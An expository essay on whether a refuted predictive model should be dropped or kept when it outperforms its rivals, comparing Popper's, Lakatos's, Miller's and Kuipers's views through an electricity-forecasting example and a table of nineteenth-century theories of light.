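# Choosing Between Refuted Predictive Models by Their Comparative Success

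## Models, refutation, and what can be decided after it

Scientists and forecasters often keep using models that have failed a test. Sometimes every available model has failed at least one, and the people who depend on them must either discard them all or keep the one that has predicted best. Philosophers of science disagree about which is right. Falsificationists think scientists should eliminate a convincingly refuted theory and look for a new one, which Kuipers (2005) calls the Rule of Elimination in *The threefold evaluation of theories*. Evaluationists, including Kuipers, rank theories by their successes and problems even after refutation. Under his Rule of Success, they drop the less successful of two theories, at least for the time being.

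Suppose the operator of a town's electricity grid has two forecasts of next year's consumption. A trend model, which extends the growth of the past ten years, gives a range of 140 to 160 gigawatt-hours. A household model, which multiplies the number of households by the average use per household, gives 90 to 110. The town then uses 176, which is 10% above the top of the trend model's range and 60% above the top of the household model's. The operator still has to buy electricity for the following year. She could discard both models, or keep the trend model because it came closer. She might first want to know what went wrong, since the answer could change which model she prefers.

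A theory is a set of general claims about how some part of the world works, such as Newton's laws of motion and gravitation. A model describes one particular system or quantity, usually in mathematical terms, so that one can calculate values from it. Some models apply a theory, as a model of the solar system applies Newton's laws, while others, like the trend model, are little more than a curve through past data. A prediction is a statement about an observable outcome derived from a theory or model. Deriving it nearly always requires auxiliary assumptions, which are claims that are not part of the theory or model itself. The household model, for instance, needs a count of households, which the operator took from the town's register. Most of the philosophical literature on refutation concerns theories, but the same logic applies to models.

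### Refutation as an inference

A false prediction refutes whatever implied it. Gillies (1995), in *The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis*, sets out the simplest form of refutation, known as modus tollens: if the hypothesis is true, a certain observation statement is true; the observation statement is false; therefore the hypothesis is false. His example is Kepler's first law, that planets move in ellipses with the Sun at one focus. Astronomers would have refuted the law if they had recorded many positions of a planet and found that no such ellipse fit them.

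Few hypotheses are as exposed as that. Newton's theory consists of three laws of motion and the law of gravity, and nobody can derive the position of a planet from those four laws alone. One has to add, among other things, that only gravitational forces act on the planets and that the Sun is far heavier than any of them. Write M for the model, A for all the auxiliary assumptions together and I for the prediction. The inference is then:

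- If M and A are both true, then I is true.
- I is false.
- Therefore M and A are not both true.

The argument is valid, but its conclusion leaves open that M is true and A is false. To conclude that M is false, one must add the premise that A is true. This is called the Duhem problem, after the French physicist Pierre Duhem, who wrote early in the twentieth century that a failed prediction shows only that "there is at least one error" among the propositions behind it, not where the error lies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* reproduces the passage.

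Kuipers adds that the error may lie not only in the auxiliary hypotheses or the background knowledge, but also in the mathematical derivation, the assumptions behind the observations, the initial conditions or the criteria for deciding that a prediction has failed. All of these have counterparts in the electricity case. The operator may have mistyped a formula, or a faulty meter may have inflated the figure of 176. The household model may assume an ordinary winter when the town did not have one, or the stated range may have been so narrow that a miss means little.

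Gillies observes that two anomalies in planetary orbits looked very similar at first, yet one required a new auxiliary assumption and the other a new theory. Newton's theory gave the wrong orbit for Uranus, then the most distant known planet. Adams and Leverrier kept the theory and gave up the auxiliary assumption that there were only seven planets. They calculated where an eighth would have to be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune less than a degree from the predicted position. Leverrier tried the same method on Mercury, whose point of closest approach to the Sun advances slightly faster than Newton's theory allows. He proposed a planet inside Mercury's orbit, called Vulcan, but nobody found it. In 1898 Newcomb put the discrepancy in Mercury's motion at 41.24 ± 2.09 seconds of arc per century, about a ninetieth of a degree. In 1915 Einstein's general theory of relativity gave 42.89 seconds,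 inside Newcomb's bounds.

Duhem thought that scientists settle such cases by "good sense", a judgement that logic does not supply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry takes Uranus and Mercury as evidence that good sense offers little help. Bamford (1989), in *Popper, Refutation and 'Avoidance' of Refutation*, is more hopeful, because he asks how much support each premise had at the time. Astronomers knew so little about the region beyond Uranus that they had little reason to believe it contained no other planet, however convenient the assumption was. It was therefore rational to give up that assumption before giving up the law of gravitation. Bamford's account explains why it made sense to look for Neptune, though it could not have guaranteed that a planet was there. It helped in both cases that astronomers could test the doubtful assumption separately, by searching for the planet.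 The operator can do the same by recounting the households.

A separate test is not always possible, and a defender can then blame the auxiliaries indefinitely. Mayo (2018), in *Tour II Falsification, Pseudoscience, Induction*, describes how biologists gave up the dogma that every infectious agent contains nucleic acid, the material of genes. Stanley Prusiner, who studied fatal brain diseases such as kuru and mad cow disease, kept finding protein but no nucleic acid in infectious preparations. Biologists dropped the dogma even though it remains logically possible that nucleic acid plays some part. Mayo argues that protecting the dogma would have stopped them from learning more about these diseases. On her account, deciding that an anomaly falsifies a hypothesis is a separate step from finding the anomaly.

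A model is therefore refuted (or falsified) when accepted evidence contradicts at least one of its predictions, granting the auxiliary assumptions. Bamford reserves "refutation" for proof, which requires that somebody know the premises and not merely grant them. By that standard forecasters would almost never refute anything, since they seldom know that their auxiliary assumptions are true. The weaker usage is more practical, but anyone who adopts it must withdraw a refutation if an auxiliary assumption turns out to be false.

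### Refuting a statistical model

The inference above needs a prediction that is either true or false, but many models give only probabilities. Suppose both of the operator's ranges were 90% ranges, so each model gives a one-in-ten chance of a value outside its range. A consumption of 176 then contradicts neither model. If each model also uses a normal distribution centred on the middle of its range, 176 or more is possible under both, with a chance of about one in 100,000 under the trend model and less than one in 10<sup>35</sup> under the household model. This difficulty is general, because a random sample is logically consistent with every statistical hypothesis under consideration, as Genin (2022) explains in *On Falsifiable Statistical Hypotheses*.

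Anyone who wants to refute a statistical model therefore has to adopt a convention. Karl Popper, the philosopher who made falsifiability the mark of a scientific theory, acknowledged that it takes "a methodological decision to regard highly improbable events as ruled out". He also asked where high improbability begins, but was reluctant to name a value. The operator could reject a model whenever the chance it gave to an outcome at least as high as the observed one falls below a threshold. With a threshold of one in a thousand, she would reject both of her models, but with one in a million she would keep the trend model.

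Low probability alone is not enough to reject a hypothesis, as Mayo points out, because any outcome is improbable if described in enough detail. Any particular sequence of 100 tosses of a fair coin has a chance of one in 2<sup>100</sup>, but nobody concludes from seeing one that the coin is biased. A test has to specify a class of outcomes that count against the hypothesis, and many classes are equally improbable. One could reject fairness if the 100 tosses give 39 or fewer heads or 61 or more, which has a chance of about 3.5% with a fair coin. One could also reject it if the first five tosses are all heads, which has a chance of about 3.1%. A sequence with 50 heads in total, including the first five tosses, would pass the first test and fail the second.

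The statisticians Neyman and Pearson proposed choosing the class of outcomes that is most probable if the hypothesis is false. This rules out the five-heads test, but it usually doesn't single out one class. A high count of heads is the best sign of a coin biased towards heads but a poor sign of one biased towards tails, so the tester must still decide which departures from the hypothesis to test for. Genin concludes that any criterion for when an event falsifies a hypothesis is at least partly arbitrary.

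But Genin argues that the arbitrariness does less damage than it seems to, since we can still ask which hypotheses are falsifiable wherever people draw the line. He counts a statistical hypothesis as falsifiable if, for any chosen error rate, there is a method that keeps the chance of a false conclusion within that rate at every sample size, and that becomes practically certain to reject the hypothesis as the sample grows if, and only if, the hypothesis is false. For example, the hypothesis that a coin is fair is falsifiable in this sense. Genin proves that exactly the same hypotheses are falsifiable under a stricter definition, which also requires that collecting more data never lower the chance of a correct rejection by more than the chosen rate. This is reassuring about statistical testing in general, but less helpful to the operator, who gets one new figure a year and cannot wait for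 the sample to grow.

Repetition is the other safeguard. Popper allowed that extremely rare events happen, and held that only reproducible deviations falsify a probability claim. Mayo finds the same idea in the statistician Ronald Fisher, who denied that an isolated significant result establishes a genuine effect. One bad year should therefore weigh less against the trend model than several in a row. Mayo also objects when people say "I know my models are false" and conclude that there is nothing left to falsify. A procedure that declares every model false whatever the data is not a test, because it would reject even a true model. We can know that a straight trend line cannot be exactly right without having found where it fails.

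### Believing, relying on and pursuing a theory

If the operator accepts that both models are refuted, what she should do next depends on what she is deciding. Philosophers often speak of "theory choice" or of "accepting" a theory, and these phrases can cover believing that the theory is true, relying on it for predictions, and working on it further. In *(Mis)Understanding scientific disagreement*, Lichtenstein (2021) finds that several influential accounts blur these together. For Bas van Fraassen, accepting a theory means believing that it fits what can be observed and committing to approach future phenomena with its concepts. Lichtenstein objects that this could be a commitment to use the theory or to develop it, and that one can do either without the other.

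Lichtenstein himself distinguishes a theory's success from its pursuit-worthiness. Success is how well the theory meets the aims of explanation and knowledge now. Pursuit-worthiness is how much it deserves further work, which depends partly on how successful it is likely to become, and partly on whether it raises important questions and offers a good way to tackle them. He claims that many disputes that appear to be about success have more to do with pursuit.

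One of his cases comes from geology in the 1960s. Vine and Matthews, and independently Morley, proposed an explanation for the magnetic anomalies around mid-ocean ridges. They supposed that new sea floor forms at a ridge and spreads outwards while the Earth's magnetic field reverses from time to time, so the rock preserves stripes of alternating polarity. Scientists at Columbia University's Lamont Geological Laboratory objected that the ages of samples collected near the Mid-Atlantic Ridge were inconsistent with a spreading sea floor. Harry Hess, who had originated the spreading hypothesis, concluded that some of the samples had been mislabelled or wrongly dated. He was partly right. Retesting showed that one piece of basalt, first dated at about 30 million years, was 3 million years old. Geologists kept finding other samples with unexpected ages and eventually complicated the theory to accommodate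 them, but by then they had accepted continental drift.

This was a Duhem problem, and Hess blamed the auxiliary assumptions. Lichtenstein asks why the two camps responded differently to the same conflict. He suggests that both could have agreed it was a serious problem for the theory, but that they differed over whether a model had to account for those samples immediately or could leave them until later. He cites James Heirtzler, one of the Lamont scientists, who recalled that "we were data-oriented at Lamont". One participant's memory is weak evidence of a whole laboratory's motives, and Lichtenstein grants that Lamont's scientists also doubted the spreading hypothesis itself. Still, the case illustrates how someone can see that a theory conflicts with the available data and reasonably keep working on it.

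The dispute between falsificationists and evaluationists differs for each of these decisions. They have little to disagree about when the decision is what to believe. Even Kuipers, who is interested in refuted theories, writes that once a hypothesis has been falsified, the plausibility of its truth "becomes and remains zero". The operator should therefore believe neither of her models, even though the trend model's error was smaller.

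Relying on a model is different, because she has to buy some amount of electricity and refusing to forecast will not help her decide how much. Even Mayo, who defends a version of Popper's view, remarks that it is not unscientific to use a strictly falsified theory for prediction, or because nothing better is available. The size of a model's errors now matters, and so do their consequences. If she must choose between the two models as they stand, the trend model is the better choice on the past year's record.

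The model that predicted worse may still be the better one to develop. Suppose a recount finds 42,000 households where the register had 25,000. With the correct count, the household model would have predicted a range of about 151 to 185 gigawatt-hours, which includes the actual 176. Its 60% miss came from an auxiliary assumption, the household count, which the operator can now correct. The trend model's miss doesn't show her what to fix. She could sensibly buy next year's electricity on the trend model's forecast while spending her research budget on the household model. An instruction to "eliminate" a refuted theory is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether to stop believing the theory, using it or trying to improve it.

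## The case for dropping a refuted theory

Kuipers gives the full Rule of Elimination as follows: "When a theory has been convincingly falsified, elimination should follow ...". He attributes this rule to naive falsificationism, along with a restricted version of his own Rule of Success that compares the successes only of theories nobody has yet falsified. If the grid operator followed the Rule of Elimination, she would drop both of her models and look for a third, even though one came much closer than the other.

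### How much of the rule Popper held

Kuipers remarks that philosophers have sometimes read Popper as a naive falsificationist, and some of Popper's writing supports that reading. In *Science: Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper (1963) holds that scientists accept a theory as long as it survives the severest tests they can design, and reject it when it fails one. They find a good theory by "eliminating many bad theories, and inventing many new ones". He compares this process to natural selection, with theories dying instead of the people who hold them, and adds that by the "fittest" theory he means a true one, not merely a useful one.

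But Popper allows people to keep using a refuted theory. He notes that most formulae used in engineering and navigation are false, and that people who know this use them with confidence. When he says a theory is eliminated, he means it is no longer a candidate for the truth. The operator could therefore buy next year's electricity based on the trend model's forecast without breaking any of Popper's rules.

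He also expects a new theory to retain the successes of the refuted theory it replaces. As Maxwell summarises the requirement in *Improve Popper and Procure a Perfect Simulacrum of Verification*, the new theory must predict everything that the old one predicted correctly, the phenomenon that refuted it, and some further phenomena. A third electricity model would have to fit the years that the trend model got right, give 176 gigawatt-hours for the year it got wrong, and correctly predict something else that the trend model did not. This requirement is demanding, so the operator may have to wait a long time for such a model.

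### Truth, explanation and excuses

Popper considers why it is reasonable to prefer theories that nobody has falsified, and replies that the only correct answer is "because we search for truth". Spelled out, his argument is:

- Scientists are looking for true theories.
- A refuted theory is false.
- A theory that has survived its tests may be true.
- Anyone looking for a true theory should prefer one that may be true to one that is false.
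- Therefore scientists should prefer the surviving theory to the refuted one.

This conclusion is weaker than the Rule of Elimination. It concerns a choice between a refuted theory and an unrefuted one, so it gives no guidance when every available theory has failed a test. The rule requires the further premise that a false theory is worthless in the search for truth, whatever its record. An evaluationist will reject that premise. If one false theory can be closer to the truth than another, scientists who keep the closer one are still searching for the truth.

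A falsificationist can reply that nobody knows how to measure closeness to the truth, whereas a counterexample shows that a theory is false, at least if the auxiliary assumptions hold. Healy raises a more basic doubt in *On Popper on Truth*. Popper adopted the correspondence theory, on which a sentence is true if it corresponds to the facts and false otherwise, and Healy finds it hard to see how this allows for degrees of truth. These are good reasons to hesitate before calling the trend model "closer to the truth", but weaker reasons to drop it, because the operator may still be better off with one of two false models than with neither, even without knowing which is closer to the truth.

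Even an unrefuted rival may not deserve preference over a refuted theory. Maxwell shows how easy such rivals are to construct. One can take Newton's theory, suppose that gravity will follow a different law after the end of 2050, and replace each failed prediction with whatever regularity observers have established. For Mercury's orbit, the resulting theory would contain the motion that astronomers measured. No physicist would take this theory seriously, even though it fits the available data better than Newton's does.

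Popper's partial answer in his essay is that we prefer an unfalsified theory only if it also solves our problems, has survived good tests and seems likely to survive more. Maxwell replies that the patchwork does better than Newton's theory by the rules of Popper's main work, *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*. He adds that in 1983 Popper thought scientists could be left to deal with such "silly" theories themselves. But if scientists are right to ignore the patchwork, they must be judging theories by something besides whether anyone has refuted them.

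A second argument for elimination denies that a refuted theory has any successes to preserve. Kuipers attributes it to realists with falsificationist leanings, a realist being someone who thinks that science aims at true theories and not just at useful ones. It runs as follows:

- A theory explains a fact only if the theory is true.
- A refuted theory is false.
- Therefore a refuted theory explains nothing, and the facts it seemed to explain do not count in its favour.
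- A theory that explains nothing is not worth keeping.
- Therefore scientists should abandon a refuted theory and look for a new one.

Kuipers answers that a success is, at a minimum, an established regularity that follows from the theory, whether or not the theory explains it. The regularity still follows after the theory is refuted. For example, the nearly elliptical orbits of the planets follow from Newton's theory, with suitable auxiliary assumptions, just as they did before 1915. For Kuipers, whether to call this an explanation depends on one's wider view of what theories are. Popper evidently thought that false theories can explain, since he wrote that Newton's dynamics, even if we regard it as refuted, continues to explain more facts than the theories of Kepler and Galileo did.

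The falsificationist still has a point, because it is easy to derive true statements from false ones. The claim that planets move in ellipses and the Moon is made of cheese implies that planets move in ellipses, but nobody would count this as a success for the part about the Moon. Anyone who credits Newton's theory with its successes must therefore explain how it differs from such a claim. Healy observes that if we do not allow a theory to be true, its predictive success looks like an inexplicable accident. An evaluationist could say that Newton's theory succeeds because much of it is nearly true. This is plausible, but it relies on the idea of closeness to the truth, which Healy finds very difficult.

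The third argument is about how scientists behave:

- A defender can blame any failed test on an auxiliary assumption.
- A defender who always does this will keep the theory whatever the tests show.
- Scientists then learn nothing by testing it.
- A rule that makes them drop refuted theories would prevent this.
- Therefore scientists should adopt such a rule.

According to *A tale of three theories* (Tambolo, 2015), Popper designed all his rules of method to ensure that nobody protects a scientific statement against falsification. Kuipers agrees that protecting a favourite theory is not very difficult, but adds that the defender may be right to do it, because the fault may lie elsewhere. When Uranus departed from the orbit predicted by Newton's theory, the fault lay in the assumption that no unknown planet was affecting it.

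The Rule of Elimination does not stop these excuses, because it applies only to a theory that someone has "convincingly" falsified. A defender of the household model who blames the town's register will deny that anyone has falsified the model, so she will never apply the rule. To stop the excuses, she would have to commit before the test to the assumptions she accepts and to what would count as a failure. She could honor that commitment and, if the model failed, still keep it and record the failure against it.

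A falsificationist might answer that if a model's defenders can record its failures and carry on, they have little reason to look for anything better, and that the threat of having to drop the model would give them one. There is some evidence against this. Tambolo quotes the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who wrote that some of the most highly esteemed research programmes "progressed in an ocean of anomalies". Their members evidently kept improving their theories without any such threat. However, Lakatos chose programmes that had done well, and the same tolerance of anomalies may have held back others.

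### Popper's case against instrumentalism

Instrumentalists treat theories as tools for calculating predictions and deny that they are true or false. Popper thought this a disastrous view of science, and Healy quotes him calling it "glorified plumbing". Popper's main objection was that people cannot refute an instrument but only discover the limits within which it works.

Popper uses aircraft to illustrate the difference between testing an instrument and testing a theory. Engineers load an airframe until it breaks to learn how much it can bear, so that pilots can stay within the limit. They do not reject every airframe that breaks. Scientists test a theory to learn whether it is false, so they look for cases where they would expect it to fail if it were false. If Newton's theory were merely an instrument, the orbit of Mercury would show only that astronomers should not use it for very precise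 work so close to the Sun.

Popper finds the instrumentalist attitude in the physicist Werner Heisenberg, who wrote that classical mechanics is exactly right wherever its concepts can be applied. Popper objects that "right" here means "applicable", so Heisenberg has said little more than that classical mechanics applies where it applies, which no observation could count against. A consistent instrumentalist also could not say that Einstein's theory is better than Newton's because it survived tests that Newton's failed, but only that the two theories have different ranges of application. Popper concludes that instrumentalism encourages complacency, because it gives scientists no reason to test the remote consequences of their theories.

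The operator would make this mistake if she responded to the figure of 176 by declaring that the trend model is reliable in years when consumption doesn't jump. She can identify those years only after they end, so no future miss could count against her claim. But she could instead make a claim that could turn out to be false by setting the limit in advance, for example by restricting the model to years in which the number of households grows by less than 2%. Popper himself grants that finding an instrument's range to be narrower than expected refutes a theory, namely that the instrument would work over the wider range. One can therefore learn from a refutation and still keep the instrument.

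Kuipers calls his approach an instrumentalist methodology. It consists of deriving predictions, testing them and recording every counterexample as a problem for the theory, even if earlier counterexamples have already falsified it. Popper has a good argument against people who explain away each failure as a limit of application, but Kuipers does not do that. The argument gives scientists a reason to look for refutations and admit them, but it does not show that they should then eliminate the theory.

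### Lakatos's three falsificationisms

Popper presented his rules as prescriptions, but Tambolo notes that he also thought they captured the best practice of great scientists. If so, the history of science can count against them. Popper's favourite example was Einstein's testing of general relativity, yet Norton (2024) finds in *The Rise and Fall of Karl Popper’s Anti-inductivism* that Einstein had no special attachment to falsificationist ideas and used whichever method he thought would work best for the problem. Lakatos had also concluded that falsificationism did not fit the history, but he tried to repair it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), he ended up radically revising Popper's criterion for separating science from non-science.

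Lakatos, in *The methodology of scientific research programmes*, which reprints his 1970 paper, distinguishes dogmatic, naive and sophisticated falsificationism. Dogmatic falsificationists believe that facts can prove an observation statement, and that a proven observation statement conclusively disproves any theory it contradicts. On this view, scientists can be certain that a theory is false but never that it is true. Lakatos rejects this because observations depend on fallible theories, such as a theory of how the telescope works. He also raises the Duhem problem, since many theories rule out an event only if nothing else interferes. To be a dogmatic falsificationist, the operator would have to regard the figure of 176 as beyond doubt, although it comes from meters that can break.

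Naive falsificationists accept that observations are fallible. They decide by convention which observation statements and background assumptions to accept for a test. If a theory conflicts with these, they count it as falsified and reject it. The Rule of Elimination expresses this position. Its adherents know that a wrong decision may lead them to reject a true theory, but they accept the risk because otherwise they might never get rid of a false one.

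For sophisticated falsificationists, a theory counts as falsified only when a better one exists. The better theory must account for the old theory's unrefuted successes and predict new facts that the old theory made improbable or ruled out, and observations must have confirmed some of these predictions. In Lakatos's example, astronomers treated Mercury's orbit for decades as one of several unsolved difficulties for Newton's theory, and it became a refutation only because general relativity explained it better. General relativity also gave nearly the same results as Newton's theory where Newton's had succeeded, and it correctly predicted how far the Sun's gravity would bend starlight. A strict naive falsificationist who accepted the nineteenth-century measurements of Mercury's orbit would have dropped Newton's theory long before there was anything to replace it.

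Lakatos uses "falsified" for what most people would call "superseded". In his sense, a theory can have known counterexamples for decades without being falsified, because falsification is a relation between a theory, its rivals and the evidence. A sophisticated falsificationist, like an evaluationist, therefore has to compare the trend model with another model before deciding whether to eliminate it.

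Popper's own position is less clear. Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, distinguished three versions of Popper, who were dogmatic, naive and sophisticated falsificationists. He thought critics had invented the dogmatic version, and that the real Popper was a naive falsificationist with some sophisticated elements.

### Better and worse among refuted theories

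One of those sophisticated elements appeared when Popper changed his mind about the aim of science. In 1934 he thought he could describe scientific method without the words "true" and "false", and Tambolo explains that progress then meant finding theories with ever greater explanatory and predictive power. By 1963 Popper was describing science as a search for truth. This aim gave him his argument for preferring unrefuted theories, but also a reason to rank the refuted ones, since some might be nearer to the truth than others. He called this nearness verisimilitude, or truthlikeness, and tried to define it by comparing the true and false consequences of theories.

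Popper now wrote that if a theory passes severe tests that its predecessor failed, we may still prefer it after it too is refuted. His example is Newton's theory, which allowed astronomers to predict small deviations from Kepler's laws. The success of these predictions showed that Newton's theory was right in cases where Kepler's was wrong. Mercury's orbit later counted against Newton's theory, but it did not restore Kepler's laws because it counted against them too. Popper extended the point to numerical predictions, where the better of two false theories may be the one whose values are closer to the true ones. He thought such rankings were most important when people know that all their theories are approximations at best, as they often do in the social sciences. The operator is in this position, and Popper would apparently have let her rank the trend model above the household model.

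David Miller, Popper's former student and assistant, left much less room for this. He was one of two philosophers who showed in 1974 that, by Popper's definition, no false theory is closer to the truth than another. Miller has also defended a strict form of critical rationalism, Popper's name for the view that we learn by criticising our conjectures and never by justifying them. In Miller's version, scientists may put forward any hypothesis without evidence for it, and tests serve only to expel false ones. Passing a test does not make a hypothesis more probable or reliable.

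If passing tests adds nothing to a theory, its past successes cannot make up for a refutation. Miller's position therefore supports the Rule of Elimination more consistently than Popper's does. But his position is hard to act on when every candidate has failed. The trend model may have forecast well for years before it missed, but on Miller's view that record gives the operator no reason to trust it next year.

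Sophisticated falsificationism, by contrast, is close to evaluationism, and Kuipers regards his method as a way of making sophisticated falsificationism precise. He and Lakatos still disagree on one point. Lakatos requires a better theory to predict more than the old one, while Kuipers also allows progress by weakening a theory. Suppose a model forecasts both the town's yearly consumption and its highest hourly demand, and only the yearly forecasts succeed. Kuipers would count dropping the hourly forecasts as an improvement, since the model would lose a problem and keep its successes. Lakatos would not count this as progress, because the shortened model predicts nothing new.

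Kuipers disagrees with naive falsificationism and with Miller, but only in some cases. He counts one theory as more successful than another only if it has no problem that the other lacks, so his Rule of Success never requires scientists to drop an unrefuted theory for a refuted one. The two sides disagree when every available theory is refuted. Under the Rule of Elimination, scientists would discard them all, while Kuipers would keep the more successful one, if there is one. They also disagree when a refuted theory has successes that its unrefuted rival lacks. A naive falsificationist would then drop the refuted theory, while Kuipers would keep both and look for a new theory that combines their successes.

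## The case for keeping the more successful theory, refuted or not

Kuipers calls checking a theory's predictions "testing" when the aim is to learn whether the theory is true, and "evaluation" when the aim is to learn which facts it accounts for and which conflict with it. A tester can stop at the first counterexample she accepts, because it answers her question. An evaluator records the counterexample and continues, because it concerns only one of the theory's many consequences.

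### From a theory to its record

Testers and evaluators both use the hypothetico-deductive method, in which they derive observable consequences from a hypothesis and check them. When the hypothesis is a theory, Kuipers divides the work into two steps. The evaluator first derives a general claim of the form "everything of kind D that meets condition C also has feature F". From Newton's theory, for example, she can derive that two pendulums of equal length, making small swings in the same place, take the same time per swing whatever their weights. She then applies the claim to particular cases, for instance by hanging a lead ball and a wooden ball on equal threads and timing them. Either she finds a case that contradicts the claim, or all her attempts to find one fail and she accepts the claim as a fact, though she can still withdraw it later.

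A case that contradicts a general claim derived from the theory is an individual problem for the theory. A derived general claim that the tester accepts is a general success. The theory's evaluation report lists its individual problems and general successes at a given time, and deriving and checking more general claims will lengthen one list or the other.

Falsification still matters in this procedure, but it applies mostly to the claims derived from a theory. If the two pendulums keep different times, and air resistance does not explain the difference, the evaluator rejects the general claim about pendulums as firmly as Popper would. She keeps the theory she derived it from and counts the failure as one more problem for that theory.

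One reason to set individual problems against general successes is that a single pendulum that deviates from the general claim can refute it, while a single one that conforms does little to establish it. Kuipers prefers this arrangement because he thinks it is closest to scientific practice and best fits his account of how success is related to truth. He also allows an evaluator to list single cases on both sides, or general facts on both sides. Single cases suit the grid operator, who tests each model against one new outcome a year.

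### When one theory is more successful than another

Write P(X) for the set of individual problems that theory X has at some time, and S(X) for the set of its general successes. Theory Y is then more successful than X if all of the following hold:

- Every member of P(Y) is also a member of P(X), so Y has no problem that X lacks.
- Every member of S(X) is also a member of S(Y), so Y has all of X's successes.
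- X has a problem that Y lacks, or Y has a success that X lacks.

This definition does not mention truth, and P(Y) can have any number of members. Kuipers (1999) writes in *Abduction Aiming at Empirical Progress or Even Truth Approximation* that a new theory may be "born refuted", meaning that it already conflicts with known facts when proposed. It is still an improvement if the old theory conflicts with those facts too and does worse elsewhere.

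The comparison depends on which problems each theory has, not how many. Suppose the operator has six years of forecasts from each model. The trend model missed years 3 and 6, and the household model missed years 2, 3 and 6. The trend model is more successful because the household model missed the same years and year 2 as well. If the household model had missed only year 2, it would have missed fewer years than the trend model, but neither model would have been more successful. Kuipers calls this divided success and concedes that it is common.

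The lists also leave out how badly a model missed. Year 6, when the town used 176 gigawatt-hours, counts as one problem for each model. On that year alone, the definition would not rank the trend model higher, even though its prediction was much closer. Kuipers hints at a remedy when he writes that the failures of a new theory should be "at least as serious" for the old one. If a less serious failure counts as an advantage, the trend model ranks higher on year 6 alone, but the operator then needs a measure of seriousness.

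New evidence can cancel a lead but cannot reverse it. Suppose the trend model misses in year 7 and the household model does not. The trend model's problems are now years 3, 6 and 7, and the household model's are still years 2, 3 and 6, so neither is more successful. But the household model cannot take the lead, because it missed year 2 and the trend model did not. The general argument runs as follows:

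- If Y is more successful than X, then X has a problem that Y lacks, or Y has a success that X lacks.
- New evidence adds problems and successes to the lists but removes none.
- X will therefore always have a problem that Y lacks, or always lack a success that Y has.
- Either is enough to prevent X from being more successful than Y.

This guarantee is weaker than it sounds. Even if the trend model missed for twenty years in a row while the household model got every year right, the household model would still not count as more successful. The guarantee also assumes, as Kuipers says, that nobody disputes the established facts. If a recount of households showed that the household model, given correct numbers, would have been right in years 2 and 6, its only remaining problem would be year 3. It would then replace the trend model as the more successful of the two on the six-year record.

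### Seven theories and thirteen facts

Kuipers illustrates the comparison with a table of seven theories about light and moving bodies, adapted from a 1962 textbook by the physicists Panofsky and Phillips. Many nineteenth-century physicists thought light was a wave in a medium called the ether. If the ether is stationary and the Earth moves through it, the speed of light measured on Earth should depend on its direction. Michelson and Morley looked for this effect in 1887 and did not find it. Lorentz then proposed that bodies contract slightly along their direction of motion through the ether, by just enough to hide the effect. In another ether theory, matter carries the ether along with it.

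The three emission theories don't use an ether. In all three, light leaves its source at a fixed speed relative to that source, but its speed after a mirror reflects it differs from one theory to another. In Einstein's special theory of relativity, light has the same speed for all observers in uniform motion. In the table, A means that theory and fact agree, D means that they disagree, and N means "not applicable".

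| Experimental fact | Stationary ether, no contraction | Stationary ether, Lorentz contraction | Ether attached to matter | Emission, original source | Emission, ballistic | Emission, new source | Special relativity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aberration of starlight | A | A | D | A | A | A | A |
| Fizeau's convection coefficient | A | A | D | A | N | N | A |
| Michelson-Morley | D | A | A | A | A | A | A |
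| Kennedy-Thorndike | D | D | A | A | A | A | A |
| Moving sources and mirrors | A | A | A | A | D | D | A |
| De Sitter's binary stars | A | A | A | D | D | D | A |
| Michelson-Morley with sunlight | D | A | A | D | D | A | A |
| Variation of mass with velocity | D | A | D | N | N | N | A |
| General mass-energy equivalence | N | N | N | N | N | N | A |
| Radiation from moving charges | A | A | N | D | D | D | A |
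| Decay of fast mesons | N | N | N | N | N | N | A |
| Trouton-Noble | D | A | A | N | N | N | A |
| Unipolar induction | D | D | N | N | N | N | A |

Every row is a general fact, so Kuipers uses the version of his definition with general facts on both sides. Agreement is better than "not applicable", which is better than disagreement. One theory is more successful than another if it does at least as well on every fact and better on at least one.

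The stationary ether theory without contraction disagrees with six facts. Lorentz's version disagrees with two of those six, the Kennedy-Thorndike result and unipolar induction (the voltage that a spinning magnet produces). It agrees with the other four and matches the older theory on the remaining seven. Lorentz's theory is therefore more successful, although two experiments refute it. Special relativity agrees with all 13 facts and is more successful than any of the others. However, Panofsky and Phillips compiled the list long after physicists had accepted relativity and may have chosen facts that relativity explains well, which makes its perfect record less impressive.

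Leaving relativity out is more instructive, since each of the other six theories disagrees with at least two facts. A physicist who followed the Rule of Elimination would discard all six. Under Kuipers's definition, Lorentz's theory is more successful than its predecessor, and the original-source and new-source theories are each more successful than the ballistic theory. (Kuipers writes that the ballistic theory is the most successful of the three emission theories, but in his table it does worse than the other two wherever they differ from it.) In the other 12 of the 15 possible pairs, each theory does better than the other on at least one fact. The definition therefore removes two theories and leaves four refuted ones, none more successful than another.

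### From a lead to a choice

Kuipers denies that a theory's greater success so far is already a reason to prefer it, and calls such a preference "instant rationality". The theory's lead depends on which tests people happen to have run. If the operator has compared her models only in years when nobody built any houses, the trend model's record is little evidence of how the two will compare when a new estate opens.

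He therefore proposes the comparative success hypothesis, which is that Y is more successful than X and will remain so. More precisely, every problem anyone ever finds for Y will also be a problem for X, and every general success anyone ever establishes for X will also be a success of Y. Observations can refute this hypothesis, but it can be true even if Y is false.

One way to test the hypothesis that Y will remain more successful than X is to derive a claim from Y that does not follow from X, and look for a counterexample. If there is one, and it is consistent with X, the hypothesis is false. Another way is to derive a claim from X that does not follow from Y. If the claim survives testing, X has a success that Y lacks, and the hypothesis is again false. For example, the operator could wait for a year in which a developer completes thousands of homes, because the household model then implies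 a jump in consumption and the trend model does not. If consumption does jump, she should give up the hypothesis that the trend model will remain more successful.

A new result can refute the more successful theory without refuting this hypothesis. In 1932 Kennedy and Thorndike published a variant of the Michelson-Morley experiment in which the two light paths had different lengths. If contraction were the only effect of moving through the ether, their measurements should have shifted as the Earth's speed changed. They found no such shift. This counted equally against Lorentz's theory and the theory without contraction, so Lorentz's theory remained the more successful of the two.

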